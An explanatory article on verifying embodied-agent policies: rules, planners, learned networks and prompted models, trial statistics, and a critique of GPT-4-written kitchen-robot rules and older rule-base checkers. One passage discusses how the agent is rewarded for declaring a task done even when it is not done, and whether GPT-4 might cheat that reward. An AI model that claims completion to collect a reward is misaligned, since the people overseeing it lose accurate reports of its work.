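# Verifying rule-based planning and learned policies in embodied agents

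## What does it mean to verify an embodied agent's decisions?

An embodied agent, such as a household robot or a driverless car, senses and acts in a physical or simulated world. Its policy maps its situation to its next action. Engineers can write the policy as rules or a program, or they can train a neural network, in which case the policy is stored in the network's numerical weights. People can read written rules, search them for gaps and sometimes prove things about them before the agent acts. Most of the evidence about a network's policy comes from running it.

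*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2018) argues that testing and simulation alone cannot ensure that autonomous robots behave correctly, and that engineers also need formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying software. Whether proofs can fill the gap depends on what a proof about a robot covers, which is easy to overstate.

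Suppose someone tells a robot to find a mug and pick it up. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026), a survey of robots that learn, describes such work as a loop. Cameras, joint encoders and touch sensors measure the robot's body and its surroundings. The robot uses these measurements to estimate the current state, for example, that the mug is on the counter and the gripper is empty. The policy picks an action based on that estimate, and a controller turns the action into motor commands. The robot's movement changes the world, and the robot measures again.

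In robotics, grounding is the step from sensor data to statements such as "the gripper is empty". The statements a robot holds as true are its beliefs, and they can be false. A camera image gives evidence of a mug's shape but doesn't establish how heavy or slippery it is. The robot's arm may block the view of the mug as it reaches, or someone may move the mug after the robot looks at it but before the robot grasps it.

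### One decision, made four ways

Suppose the robot sees the mug one metre straight ahead. The sensible next action is to move forward. A robot can select that action in at least four ways.

An agent can use production rules, which are if-then rules. The agent matches each rule's condition against its working memory, which holds its current knowledge and goals, and the rule's result is an action or a subtask. Soar and ACT-R, the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures (general frameworks of memories and processes for building agents), both work this way. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) gives a rule that closely fits the mug example. If the goal is to pick up an object, and the robot sees the object, is lined up with it, is not yet close enough to it and has nothing in the way, the rule proposes moving forward. A separate rule defines "close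 enough", which is eight inches in Laird's example.

The agent repeats a cycle of matching, selecting and applying rules. It first compares the conditions of its rules with working memory. Often more than one rule matches; for example, the robot could also turn to inspect a second mug. The agent then selects one matching rule and applies it, which changes working memory or sends a command to the motors.

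The architectures differ in what they select. ACT-R chooses among the rules themselves, based on how well each one matches and on its utility, a number that the system adjusts from reward. Utility therefore separates whether a rule applies from whether acting on it is desirable, a distinction made in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026). Soar chooses among operators, such as "move forward". *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) explains that some rules propose operators, others evaluate them, and others carry out the selected one. A Soar proposal lasts only while its condition holds, so if someone pushes a chair into the robot's path, the proposal to move forward disappears.

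When no rule in Soar proposes an operator, or when the preferences among operators conflict, an impasse arises and the agent starts working on the subproblem of resolving it. This helps anyone checking the rules, because an impasse shows where the rules have a gap that affects a decision. It does not help them find an incorrect rule, which can fire without causing an impasse.

The robot can instead use a planner. A planner works from a planning domain, a written description of the possible actions with the preconditions and effects of each. Preconditions are statements that must be true before the action can go ahead. Effects are statements that the action makes true or false. In PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, picking something up might look like this:

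```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?object ?place)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?place)
                     (on ?object ?place)
                     (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?object)
               (not (on ?object ?place))
               (not (hand-empty))))
```

The planner takes a goal and the statements that are true now, and searches for a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is executed and the goal is true at the end. Here the plan is to go to the counter and then pick up the mug. The robot moves forward because it must be at the counter to pick up the mug. A physical arm also needs a grasp angle and a collision-free path. PDDLStream, one of the systems that Gao and colleagues review, adds procedures that propose and check these values, and it revises the plan when the values fail. Its guarantees still depend on actions, conditions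 and geometric models that people specified by hand.

A learned policy produces the same action without such a description. One common form is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Given an image of the mug and the words "pick up the mug", it outputs movement targets. The network contains no explicit condition that nothing is in the way. It may well steer around obstacles, perhaps better than the rule does, but someone has to put an obstacle there to find out.

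Finally, the robot can ask a prompted model, a general language or vision-language model that receives a description of the situation at run time and returns an action. *Augmenting Cognitive Architectures with Large Language Models* (Joshi and Ustun, 2023) proposes building such prompts from the agent's goals, its current situation and the operators under consideration. It allows for the model suggesting something that the robot has no skill for or that its current state makes impossible. The reply is in plain words, so it is easy to read, but one reply to one prompt does not determine what the model will answer next time.

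Robots often combine these approaches. A language model may choose among skills that are themselves learned policies, or a planner may call a neural network to do the grasping. A claim to have verified "the robot" may therefore cover only one of its parts.

### Verification, and the properties it needs

Verification, in the strict sense, means showing by proof or exhaustive search that every behaviour of a stated model has a stated property. The property is a precise statement of what the agent must always, never or eventually do. In model checking, a program searches all the model's reachable states. If the property fails, the search can return a counterexample, which is a state or sequence of steps that violates the property.

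As a simple example, suppose a rule closes a robot's gripper on a mug when the mug is in view and within reach. The property to verify is that the gripper never closes on the mug while already holding something. Three yes-or-no facts (in view, within reach, gripper full) give eight situations to check. When all three facts are true, the rule fires and the property fails. This counterexample shows that the rule also needs to require an empty gripper. Thirty yes-or-no facts would give more than a billion situations, so programs do the searching, and searching a detailed model is hard even for a program.

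Engineers elsewhere use "verification" more loosely. NASA, the US space agency, uses it to mean confirming that a product satisfies its specified requirements, which can be done by test or demonstration. Running a robot can therefore verify it in NASA's sense, but not in the strict sense that the claim "provably safe" depends on.

Most properties of interest come in two kinds. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, write them in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time:

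- □¬bad: at all future moments, nothing bad is happening. ("Never.")
- ◇good: at some future moment, something good happens. ("Eventually.")

Computer scientists call a requirement that something never happen a safety property, and a requirement that something eventually happen a liveness property. An agent usually needs both. A robot that stays switched off will never drop a mug, but it won't fetch one either, and a robot required only to fetch the mug eventually may knock glasses off the counter on the way. A single violation refutes a safety property, but no finite run can refute a pure liveness property, because the robot might still find the mug later, so in practice people add a deadline.

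Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recommend a notation with room for deadlines and for measured quantities, signal temporal logic. One of their examples concerns an arm that should push a bowl without touching the table:

□((contact > 100) → (z > 0.25))

One formal requirement for a robot arm is that the height z of its end must exceed 0.25 whenever the contact sensor reads above 100. A computer can score any recorded run against this requirement, including a run of a learned policy. This is testing, and it would be verification only if the check covered every run that a model of the robot allows.

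Dennis and colleagues propose checking □B¬bad, which means that at every moment the agent believes (B) that nothing bad is happening, instead of checking that nothing bad ever happens. The model checker supplies the agent with every possible combination of incoming perceptions and examines what the agent chooses in response, so nobody has to model the agent's environment. However, the guarantee covers only the agent's decisions, not their effects. A kitchen robot that passes may never choose to swing its arm through a space where it believes there is a mug, but it may still smash a mug that its camera missed.

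Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that any model of the real world carries assumptions about how the world behaves, and that these end up buried so deep in the model that users, and even the modellers, may not see them. That is a good reason to keep the two questions apart, though some other method must then answer the second, whether the beliefs are true.

### What a run of successes is worth

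Testing means running the agent in some situations and observing what it does. It works on all four kinds of policy and exercises the real sensors and gripper, which a proof about a model does not. Its weakness is that the agent can face far more situations than anyone can test.

Say the robot fetches the mug in 15 trials out of 15. Let p be its true chance of failing on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the clean record, set this chance equal to 5% and solve:

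(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 15, the formula gives about 18%. A robot that fails almost one time in five could produce this record without great luck. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same formula for small medical studies in which no patient suffers the side effect under study, and warns doctors not to conclude from such a study that the treatment is harmless.

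| Trials, all successful | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For larger n the bound is close to 3/n, so cutting it to a tenth takes about ten times as many trials. The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, n trials without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular robot's failure rate is below the bound.

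The formula assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the conditions that matter. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) explicitly treats each trial as an independent draw from one distribution of real environments. Fifteen attempts in one afternoon, with one mug on one counter, don't meet that assumption if the environments of interest are the world's kitchens. Gao and colleagues point out that trials may be correlated through a shared setup or operator, and that an episode of a thousand steps still counts as one trial. Kress-Gazit and colleagues list sunlight, backgrounds and the placement of objects among the conditions that can change unnoticed during an evaluation, and learned policies are highly sensitive to them. The formula no longer applies once the robot moves to a different kitchen.

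### Validation and interpretability

Validation means judging whether the stated model and property are the right ones for the real task. In NASA's terms, verification addresses the question "Was the end product realized right?" and validation addresses "Was the right end product realized?"

An anecdote from Kress-Gazit and colleagues shows why the second question needs its own answer. Three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate over the table, put the cup down and tip it over. Two called this a failure and one a success. Neither a proof nor more trials could have settled the matter, because they disagreed about what the task was.

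Interpretability, which is also distinct from verification, is how well a person can tell from a policy what it will do and why. People often confuse the two because written rules tend to do well on both. The grasping rule with two conditions is easy to read, but it is wrong. A model checker might also pass ten thousand machine-generated rules that no person could follow.

In the other pairs, too, one property can hold without the other. A network can succeed in all fifteen trials without anyone having proved anything about it. Engineers can prove that a robot never closes a full gripper on a mug, but the owner may find that getting a clean mug was what mattered. Even when everyone agrees on the right requirement, the robot may fail to meet it.

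### Where a false assumption can sit

A false assumption is something untrue that the agent's decision relies on. It can be in a rule, a belief about the current scene, or the agent's interpretation of the goal. The resulting failures may look alike to an observer, but they need different repairs.

The PDDL rule above says that picking up the mug always results in "holding the mug", but real grippers sometimes close on a handle and slip. The rule is therefore false for this robot in every kitchen, and a better camera would not correct it. To fix the rule, someone must rewrite the action so that closing the gripper counts as an attempt. The robot must then confirm the grasp from the gripper's width, the load on the arm or the camera.

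An agent can hold a wrong belief even when all its rules are correct. For example, a robot may have seen a mug on the counter this morning that somebody has since put in the dishwasher. Laird describes how Soar agents can query their memory of past episodes for an object's last known location. Looking there is a reasonable policy, but the memory may be out of date. A fresh look can correct the belief if the robot has a clear view of the spot; without one, the mug could be there but hidden. This is a particular problem for agents that make the closed-world assumption, which treats every unrecorded statement as false, because they may conclude that a hidden mug is gone.

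The goal can be wrong even when the rules and beliefs are right. For example, someone asks a robot to "find the mug", and an engineer writes the goal as "eventually, a mug is in view". The robot turns to the shelf, sees a mug, and stops. It has met the written goal, but the person wanted the blue mug in hand. In a similar case from Gao and colleagues, flawless scrubbing motions do not establish that a cup is clean, so cleanliness needs its own criterion.

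A wrong rule can also produce a wrong belief. If the planning domain treats every grasp as successful, the robot will record that it holds the mug even after the mug has slipped. In a related example from Gao and colleagues, a gripper closes without securing the cup, and this event "records an outcome, not its cause". The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late.

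Verification catches some of these errors better than others. It works best on errors in the rules, as the full gripper showed, but only where the model is accurate. In planning, the written actions often serve as the model too, so a proof that the robot ends up holding the mug will succeed because the domain wrongly guarantees the grasp. Checking every combination of perceptions can establish that the agent responds acceptably to whatever it believes, but it cannot make the perceptions accurate. Verification does not detect a wrong goal, because the proof takes the goal as given, so finding that error requires validation.

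Learned policies can go wrong in the same three ways, but their weights have no separate entries for rules, beliefs and goals. If a network sends the arm to an empty stretch of counter, it may have mislocated the mug, learned a bad habit from its training examples, or picked the wrong object from the instruction. To tell these apart, an observer has to vary the scene and the wording and run the robot again.

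## What happened when a simulated kitchen robot used written rules?

A household robot needs many more rules than the one for approaching a mug, and writing them by hand is slow. In *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model*, Zhu and Simmons (2024) had GPT-4 write them instead. They then tested the rule-based agent and a prompted model on the same chores in a simulated kitchen, and concluded that the rule-based agent is "verifiable such that it does not make false assumptions".

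Zhu and Simmons used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so their study is out of date as evidence of how well prompted models do chores. The claim about written rules doesn't go out of date in the same way, and they published enough of their prompts, rules and failures for others to test it.

### How GPT-4 wrote the rules

The agent learned five families of tasks in a fixed order: exploring a receptacle (such as a cabinet, sink or countertop), finding an object, picking up an object and placing it somewhere, slicing an object, and putting away the things on the countertops. The researchers gave the agent only the names of the families and did not tell it how to do a task or when a task was finished.

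For each task family, the simulator filled in the blanks to make a specific task, such as "find an egg", and the agent tried it with the rules it had. When no rule matched, the agent asked GPT-4 for an action and then for a general rule that would have led to that action. In *Cognitive Framework for Preference Adaptation in Human-AI Interaction*, an undergraduate thesis that extends the study, Zhu reports that ten practice tasks per family were enough.

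The preprint by Zhu and Simmons gives an example in which the robot has to slice a lettuce. It is at the sink, holding the lettuce in its gripper, and has not yet found a knife. GPT-4 receives a text summary of this situation and a list of possible actions, and suggests putting the lettuce on a particular countertop to free the gripper. Prompted again for the principle behind this choice, GPT-4 first writes a rule about this lettuce and this countertop, then replaces both with variables. The general rule applies when the robot has to slice something it is already holding, its current location is unsuitable for slicing, and the kitchen has a countertop. A third prompt turns the English rule into a Python function that tests these conditions and returns the action.

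Every rule therefore goes through two translations, from one decision to a general English rule and then from English to code, and either can go wrong. As a first check, the agent replays the new function on the situation that prompted it and confirms that the conditions hold there. The lettuce rule failed this replay. Its code tried to look up whether this particular sink was a suitable place for slicing, but the agent's store of general facts didn't contain that information. GPT-4 rewrote the test to use a list of suitable places, containing only countertops, but the code printed in the preprint has the condition backwards. It rejects any situation in which the robot is not already at a countertop, which is when the English rule should apply. A second replay at the sink should expose that mistake.

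A replay cannot expose mistakes that cause failures only in other situations. The first version of the lettuce function selects the nearest countertop with Python's `min` function, then checks whether it found one. In a kitchen without countertops, `min` raises an error before the program reaches that check. The training kitchen had several countertops, so the replay would not trigger this error.

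The store of general facts holds statements such as "eggs are commonly stored in the fridge", each marked true or false. A missing statement counts as unknown rather than false, so the agent avoids the closed-world assumption. When a rule depends on an unknown statement, the agent queries GPT-4, which returns true, false or unknown, and stores the answer for later tasks. GPT-4 also writes the rules, and there is no independent check on the facts it supplies.

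Once the agent has practised a family of tasks, GPT-4 also acts as a critic. It reads the English versions of the rules and keeps, edits or deletes each one, mainly to remove unnecessary conditions. In an example from Zhu, a rule for moving to an object's known location required an empty gripper. The robot can move with its gripper full, so the critic removed the condition.

The critic also writes a summary of when each task is finished, which later prompts use. Its summary for "find" requires the robot to have the object in its gripper, but the researchers' test required only that the object be in view. Zhu and Simmons acknowledge that such summaries may not match what a person intended. Here the difference added at most a little work, but checking the rules would not reveal it because it concerns the goal.

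### A rule that leaves something out

Zhu and Simmons give an example of a faulty rule that GPT-4 might write for picking up and placing. In slightly different words, it is:

```
IF   the task is to move <object> to <place>
AND  the robot can see <object>
AND  the gripper holds nothing
THEN pick up <object>
```

The rule is easy to read and sounds sensible, but it doesn't check whether the object is already where it belongs. A robot that follows it can put a mug in the cabinet, see the mug there, notice that its gripper is empty, and take the mug out again. Better perception would not help, because the robot already knows where the mug is.

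A search through the possible situations could find this fault before the robot moves. Zhu and Simmons instead check for loops at run time. The agent records the states it passes through and the rules that connect them, and a depth-first search looks for a route back to an earlier state. If it finds one, the agent asks GPT-4 for a different action. This can stop the robot from moving the mug in and out forever, but it leaves the faulty rule in place. It also misses errors that don't produce a loop, such as putting the mug in the oven and declaring the task done.

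The agent also learns which rules to prefer. Each rule has a utility U, which the agent updates when it declares a task done:

U_after = (N · U_before + γ^Δt) / (N + 1)

N is the number of times the agent has applied the rule, Δt is the time from applying the rule to declaring the task done, and γ is 0.95. The utility is a running average that gives more credit to steps closer to the end of the task. The rule that declares the task done gets a credit of 1, and a rule applied three steps earlier gets 0.95³, or about 0.86. Only rules on the shortest path from start to finish get credit, so steps in a loop get none.

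When several rules match, the agent picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(Uᵢ), where Uᵢ is the rule's utility. Zhu and Simmons describe this as prioritising the better rule, but the preference is weak. Suppose the mug is already in the cabinet and two rules match: a correct one that declares the task done, with a utility of 1, and the faulty one that picks the mug up, with a utility of 0.86. The agent would pick the faulty rule about 46% of the time. Even a rule with a utility of 0 would be picked over a single rule with a utility of 1 about 27% of the time.

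A bigger problem is that the agent receives the reward when it declares a task done, whether or not the task is done. Zhu and Simmons reply that GPT-4 has no incentive to cheat because it has no information about the reward, and they tell it to choose "done" only if it is "absolutely certain". This may well prevent cheating, but a rule that mistakenly ends a task early still receives the same reward as one that ends it correctly.

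The utilities reduced the number of steps the agent took but did not change its success rates. When Zhu ran the agent without them, the average number of steps rose from 15.80 to 20.67 for finding and from 29.13 to 33.27 for slicing.

### The kitchen tests

The tests took place in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. The agent trained in one kitchen, where it acquired 27 rules, and then worked in another with a different floor plan. The simulator gave it the correct label and attributes of any object that was within 1.6 metres or appeared large enough in the image. The agent also knew from the start where the cabinets, fridge and other large receptacles were, but not what was in them.

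The finding and slicing tasks each used five target objects in three arrangements, for 15 instances per task. Clearing the countertops also had 15 instances, but these came from three runs with five objects each. During the tests, the rule-based agent could query GPT-4 for an action if no rule matched, but it could not learn new rules. The prompted agent queried GPT-4 for every action, using the same prompts. The table gives the average number of steps and the average number of tokens, which are the fragments of text that a language model processes and produces.

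| Task | Agent | Success | Success without GPT-4 | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | Prompted | 14/15 | – | 15.67 | 54,754 |
| Find an object | Rule-based | 15/15 | 12/15 | 15.80 | 917 |
| Slice an object | Prompted | 15/15 | – | 28.20 | 102,807 |
| Slice an object | Rule-based | 15/15 | 15/15 | 29.13 | 0 |
| Clear the countertops | Prompted | 15/15 | – | 5.13 | 18,925 |
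| Clear the countertops | Rule-based | 15/15 | 15/15 | 7.47 | 0 |

The clearest result is the saving in tokens. According to the preprint by Zhu and Simmons, testing the prompted agent cost about $120, while generating all the rules cost less than $40, and the rules can be reused at almost no cost.

The rules alone failed in three of the finding trials. The published paper attributes the failures to objects that were absent from the training kitchen, while the preprint attributes them to objects that were absent from the scene. Either way, the rules had a gap, and the agent completed the tasks once it could ask GPT-4 for help. This kind of gap is relatively harmless because the agent can detect that no rule applies.

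The rule-based agent took 46% more steps than the prompted agent to clear the countertops, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.001). Zhu and Simmons traced the extra steps to a single rule, which moves an object from the countertop to an empty receptacle. The rule-based agent therefore looked for a new empty cabinet for every object, while the prompted agent put several objects in the same one. The task didn't require empty cabinets, and the critic was supposed to remove needless conditions like this one but didn't. In a kitchen with more objects to clear than empty cabinets, the rule would eventually stop matching.

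The success rates don't capture every difference between the agents. The rule-based agent always carried food to a countertop before slicing it, whereas the prompted agent sliced an apple inside the fridge where it found it, and both counted as successes. The stated goal of the clearing task was to move objects to suitable storage places, but the researchers scored only whether the objects had been moved from the countertops to somewhere else. Both agents scored 15 out of 15, but this doesn't establish that the places were suitable.

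### Does the rule-based agent avoid false assumptions?

The claim that it does is based on the one failure in the table. When asked to find a mug, the prompted agent treated the request as one for a cup and stopped searching before looking in the sink, where the mug was. The rule-based agent found the mug.

One failure is not enough to show that the two agents differ in reliability. If they were equally reliable, a single failure would be the prompted agent's half the time. Completing 15 trials without a failure also doesn't establish that an agent makes no false assumptions, since that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%.

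The simulator labelled mugs and cups correctly for both agents, so the prompted agent's error was in reading the goal, not in recognising the objects. The test therefore gives no evidence about whether written rules stop a robot from confusing mugs with cups when it has to recognise them by camera, which is a separate problem of grounding. Zhu lists the reliance on perfect perception, with no allowance for uncertainty, as one limitation of the approach.

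Written rules did help here. The rule for ending a search requires the gripper to hold the object named in the task. As the lettuce code shows, the generated functions test such a condition by comparing the simulator's label for the object with the word in the task. Comparing "cup" with "mug" this way gives the same result every time, and a language model can't decide partway through a search that a cup will do. Someone can also read the comparison in advance and predict what the robot will do.

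In the thesis, Zhu argues more carefully that because the conditions are deterministic, "there won't be unexpected false assumptions". This is closer to the truth, but a deterministic rule can still contain a false assumption. The rule about empty cabinets did, and the robot followed it every time. A strict comparison of names can also be the wrong test. If someone asks for a cup but would accept a mug, a robot that accepts only objects labeled "Cup" may search the whole kitchen for nothing. Whether a mug counts as a cup depends on what the person wants, which can't be determined from the code.

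Zhu and Simmons also write that the rules "can be formally verified". That may be true, but they neither stated a property to verify nor ran a proof. They propose converting the rules into a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an action, and they show examples in the preprint. They also note that the trees are not fully equivalent to the agent, because the agent chooses at random among the rules that match. A proof about one of these trees might therefore not hold for the robot. A sound proof would have to cover every matching rule the agent could pick.

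Such a proof would cover only the 27 rules from this run. Training took about 1,400 steps, and neither GPT-4 nor the simulator's physics behaves the same way every time. Zhu and Simmons warn that small early differences could lead to very different rules, so they published their rules and logs. Anyone who repeats the training would have to verify the new rules from scratch.

### From rules to structured policies

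In the undergraduate thesis, Zhu tested whether GPT-4 could adapt rules to people's preferences. Seven participants watched a video of a simulated robot making breakfast with 28 hand-written rules, then requested 46 changes. GPT-4 revised the rules successfully for 38 of them, by what Zhu calls a very lenient standard. One of its failures was a rule that marked the task of heating milk as done if the milk was *not* hot. When a participant said that bread should be in cabinets, GPT-4 wrote a rule for looking for bread there rather than for putting it there. Zhu found these errors by reading the rules, an advantage that network weights do not offer. Zhu did not test the hypothesis that ordinary users would find such agents easier to understand and trust.

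If-then rules are a poor fit for continuous movement. "Slow down before a corner" doesn't specify how much to slow down or when. The master's thesis *Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans* (Zhu, 2026) uses a language model to turn a person's instructions into a program made of named quantities, such as "target speed", and the connections between them. Recorded demonstrations then determine the numbers.

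This works well with little data. In Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft, a structured policy with 15 adjustable numbers had a success rate more than 20% higher than that of a neural network of similar size trained on the same demonstrations. It also beat a network with 25 times as many parameters, by at least 7%. In a car-racing game, the language model produced this formula from an instruction to steer less at high speed:

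steering = weight × (target heading − current heading) × (1 − speed)

A reader can see from the formula that steering fades to zero as the speed approaches 1, and that if the speed reading ever rose above 1, the last factor would become negative and the car would steer the wrong way. An ordinary network could depend on the scale of its inputs in the same way, but nobody would discover this by looking at its weights.

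Zhu then had 34 people teach a car to drive, half using only demonstrations and half also giving instructions. Those who could give instructions used 44% less demonstration data to reach a similar speed on the training track, and their policies did better on new tracks. *InterPReT* (2026), the published version of this study, explains that people rarely specify everything, so the language model fills in the rest from its own knowledge. When the model had to write the whole structure without instructions, the resulting policies did worse in every condition. Zhu suggests this happened because the model's own assumptions conflicted with the demonstrations.

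Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) look for these conflicts directly in *Iterative Policy Structure Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis*. They describe a language model that adds a term to a racing policy to counteract spinning, but an expert driver sometimes steers *with* the rotation in sharp turns. Fitting the term to the expert's driving can then reverse its effect, making the car swerve from side to side. Anyone who checks the policy by reading it could miss this, because the term still looks as if it prevents spins.

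Their remedy is to have the language model write tests of what each part of the policy should do, run them on recordings of the policy in action, and revise the program. One test checked whether the car steered back towards the centre after leaving the track, which it did in only 14.9% of the off-track steps. The model then added a term for recovery. Over several revisions, the average score in car racing rose from 766.5 to 882.0, about the level of the human demonstrations. When the model had to revise the program without any results from running it, the score fell sharply.

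Some of the repairs guarantee more than a test can. The language model can rewrite a coefficient so that it can never be negative, which makes its sign correct for every input, including untested ones. But most of the method still relies on testing, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may not anticipate every way to fail, so some problems may never be found.

### Checking a language model's answers before using them

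Zhu and Simmons let GPT-4 supply both the rules and the facts behind them. Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024) give the language model a smaller role in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*. Their system, STARS, is part of an agent built on Soar. It prompts the model for goals, such as the mug being in the closed cupboard, and the agent plans the actions itself.

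Before the agent adopts a goal, it internally simulates using the answer. It checks whether it can parse the sentence, whether each object mentioned matches something it can see, and whether it can perform the actions the goal requires. For example, if the answer is to put the dish rack in the cabinet, the agent looks up whether it can grab a dish rack. If the answer fails a check, the agent sends back the specific objection ("Rack is not grabbable") and requests new answers. A language model then chooses among the answers that pass.

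These checks were needed often, because over 70% of the language model's answers were unusable when the agent was tidying a simulated kitchen. The table shows the share of required outcomes that the agent achieved in three tasks.

| Task | Objects | Prompting without checks | STARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the kitchen | 35 | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Store groceries | 15 | 66.7% | 94.4% |
| Organise an office | 12 | 35.7% | 92.9% |

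Collecting more answers without analysing them did not improve the result, which fell to 21.4% in the office. The checks are better than a replay because they compare the model's answer with the agent's perception and its knowledge of what it can grab, neither of which came from the model. The checks are only as reliable as that information, and here too the perception was simulated.

The kitchen had the lowest completion rate of the three tasks because the agent could not tell clean dishes from dirty ones. For example, a mug on the table was supposed to go in the sink or dishwasher, while a mug in the dish rack was supposed to go in the cupboard. Every goal the agent adopted was reasonable, in that some user might have wanted it, but many were wrong for this kitchen. Checks on whether the robot can understand and carry out a goal do not catch that kind of error. When Kirk and colleagues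 told the language model to assume that dishes on the table or counter were dirty, completion rose to 92.5%. When they had a person review the proposed goals, it rose to 100% in all three tasks. The person mostly answered yes or no, and the kitchen review took 127 words, compared with 403 when the language model's answers had not been checked first.

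## How can a set of rules be checked for errors?

People found most of the faults in the kitchen robot's rules by reading the rules or watching the robot run. A program can do part of this work. The oldest such programs need only the rules, not a robot or a simulator.

### Reading rules without running them

Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, describe a checker for ONCOCIN, a set of if-then rules that advised doctors at Stanford on treating cancer patients. The checker looks for four faults:

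- Conflict: two rules match in the same situation but give incompatible results.
- Redundancy: two rules match in the same situation and give the same result.
- Subsumption: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so whenever it matches, the other does too.
- Missing rule: a situation needs a result and no rule supplies one.

The checker collects all the rules that decide the same thing, such as the dose of one drug in one treatment. It lists every fact that those rules test and builds a table with a row for each combination of the facts' values. Then it finds which rules match each row.

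In one example, seven rules set the dose of the drug cytoxan. They test whether the patient's blood counts allow a full dose, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it is the first cycle after significant radiation. The table has eight rows, one for each combination of these three yes-or-no facts. Rule 76 is a default, which ONCOCIN tries only if the ordinary rules fail.

| Blood counts allow full dose | First cycle | First since radiation | Matching rules | Finding |
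|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 80, default 76 | None |
| No | Yes | Yes | 667, 67 | Redundancy |
| Yes | Yes | No | Default 76 | None |
| No | Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
| Yes | No | Yes | 82, default 76 | None |
| No | No | Yes | 600, 69 | Conflict |
| Yes | No | No | Default 76 | None |
| No | No | No | None | Missing rule |

Rule 69 reduces the dose because of the patient's poor blood counts, and rule 600 does not. ONCOCIN stops at the first ordinary rule that succeeds, so the dose would depend on which of the two it tried first. The checker cannot determine which rule is wrong, but a doctor who sees them side by side probably can.

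The table has only eight rows because the checker, like the rules, treats every cycle after the first the same way. If the sixth cycle needed its own rule and nobody had written one, the table would not show that it was missing.

Only a conflict is certain to be an error. Redundant rules may do no harm until someone edits one copy but not the other. A missing rule may correspond to a situation that cannot occur. Suwa and colleagues give the example of a pregnant man in the 1984 version of *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*. They therefore leave the final judgement to an expert. They report that the checker found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, as well as conflicts and redundancies, most of which arose because someone had assigned a rule to the wrong drug or treatment.

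Later programs looked for more kinds of fault. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) describes CHECK, which also finds circular chains of rules, conditions that nothing can satisfy and conclusions that the system can never reach. Other programs find contradictions that don't appear when rules are compared two at a time. For example, one rule may conclude that teaching assistants are staff, and another that enrolled teaching assistants are students. If nobody may be both staff and student, the rules contradict each other as soon as a teaching assistant enrols. The checker can find this only if someone has specified that restriction.

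These wider searches take more computation. Preece and Shinghal (1994), in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, compare how long each kind of check takes. Looking for conditions that nothing can satisfy takes time roughly proportional to the number of rules. Checking every pair in a set of a thousand rules takes about half a million comparisons. Tracing every chain of rules takes about b^d steps, where b is the average number of conditions in a rule and d is the average length of a chain. With three conditions per rule, chains of four rules give 81 paths and chains of eight give 6,561. Preece and Shinghal still found such searches feasible on real systems, where chains tend to be short. They also insist that these programs find only symptoms of probable errors.

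Preece (2001), in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, could find only five studies of how well such checks catch errors. In one, researchers planted faults in a system of 41 rules, and a basic checker found between 19% and 38% of them, depending on the stage of development at which the faults entered. Tests based on what the system was supposed to do found between 62% and 92%. The comparison favors testing, because the checker compared only pairs of rules and the system was small enough to test exhaustively. In another study, people looking for planted faults in nuclear-power systems found almost twice as many with a checker as without one, in 18% less time. In a third, two checkers and a test generator together found at least 61% of the faults planted in each version of a 207-rule aerospace system. Few of those faults were found by more than one tool,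 which is a good reason to use several.

Rules for robots are also harder to check. ONCOCIN's rules draw conclusions, and two different doses for one patient cannot both be right. A robot's rules often only propose actions, so two of them can match at the same time without either being wrong. Preece's survey *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* notes that checkers of this kind work poorly on production rules written as step-by-step procedures, because the checkers ignore the order of events.

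The kitchen rule that takes a mug back out of the cabinet doesn't contradict the rule for putting the mug away, because the two rules match at different times. But they form a loop, because each action changes the kitchen so that the other rule matches next. To find the loop without running the robot, a checker needs to know what the actions do.

### Checking rules, beliefs and planned actions together

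Qu and Veres (2018), in *Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning*, give the checker some of that knowledge by putting the robot's beliefs, the action it is considering, its predictions and its rules into one model. Each statement in the model is true, false or still unknown. When a rule's condition holds, the rule sets one or more statements to true or false.

The checker applies all the matching rules at once, updates the statements and repeats. The reasoning is stable if the statements stop changing. The reasoning is inconsistent if two rules set the same statement to opposite values at the same moment, or if a rule reverses something the robot had observed or already worked out. Qu and Veres also describe a looser version that permits such reversals as long as the reasoning becomes stable, since an observation may be mistaken.

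One example is a household robot that sees something rolling across a table, which may be a glass or only a light effect. The robot has rules of simple physics: a rolling object falls unless the robot stops it, and an object that falls breaks. It also has rules about its own conduct: letting an object break is a wrong action, and trying to handle something that is not there means its sensing was wrong.

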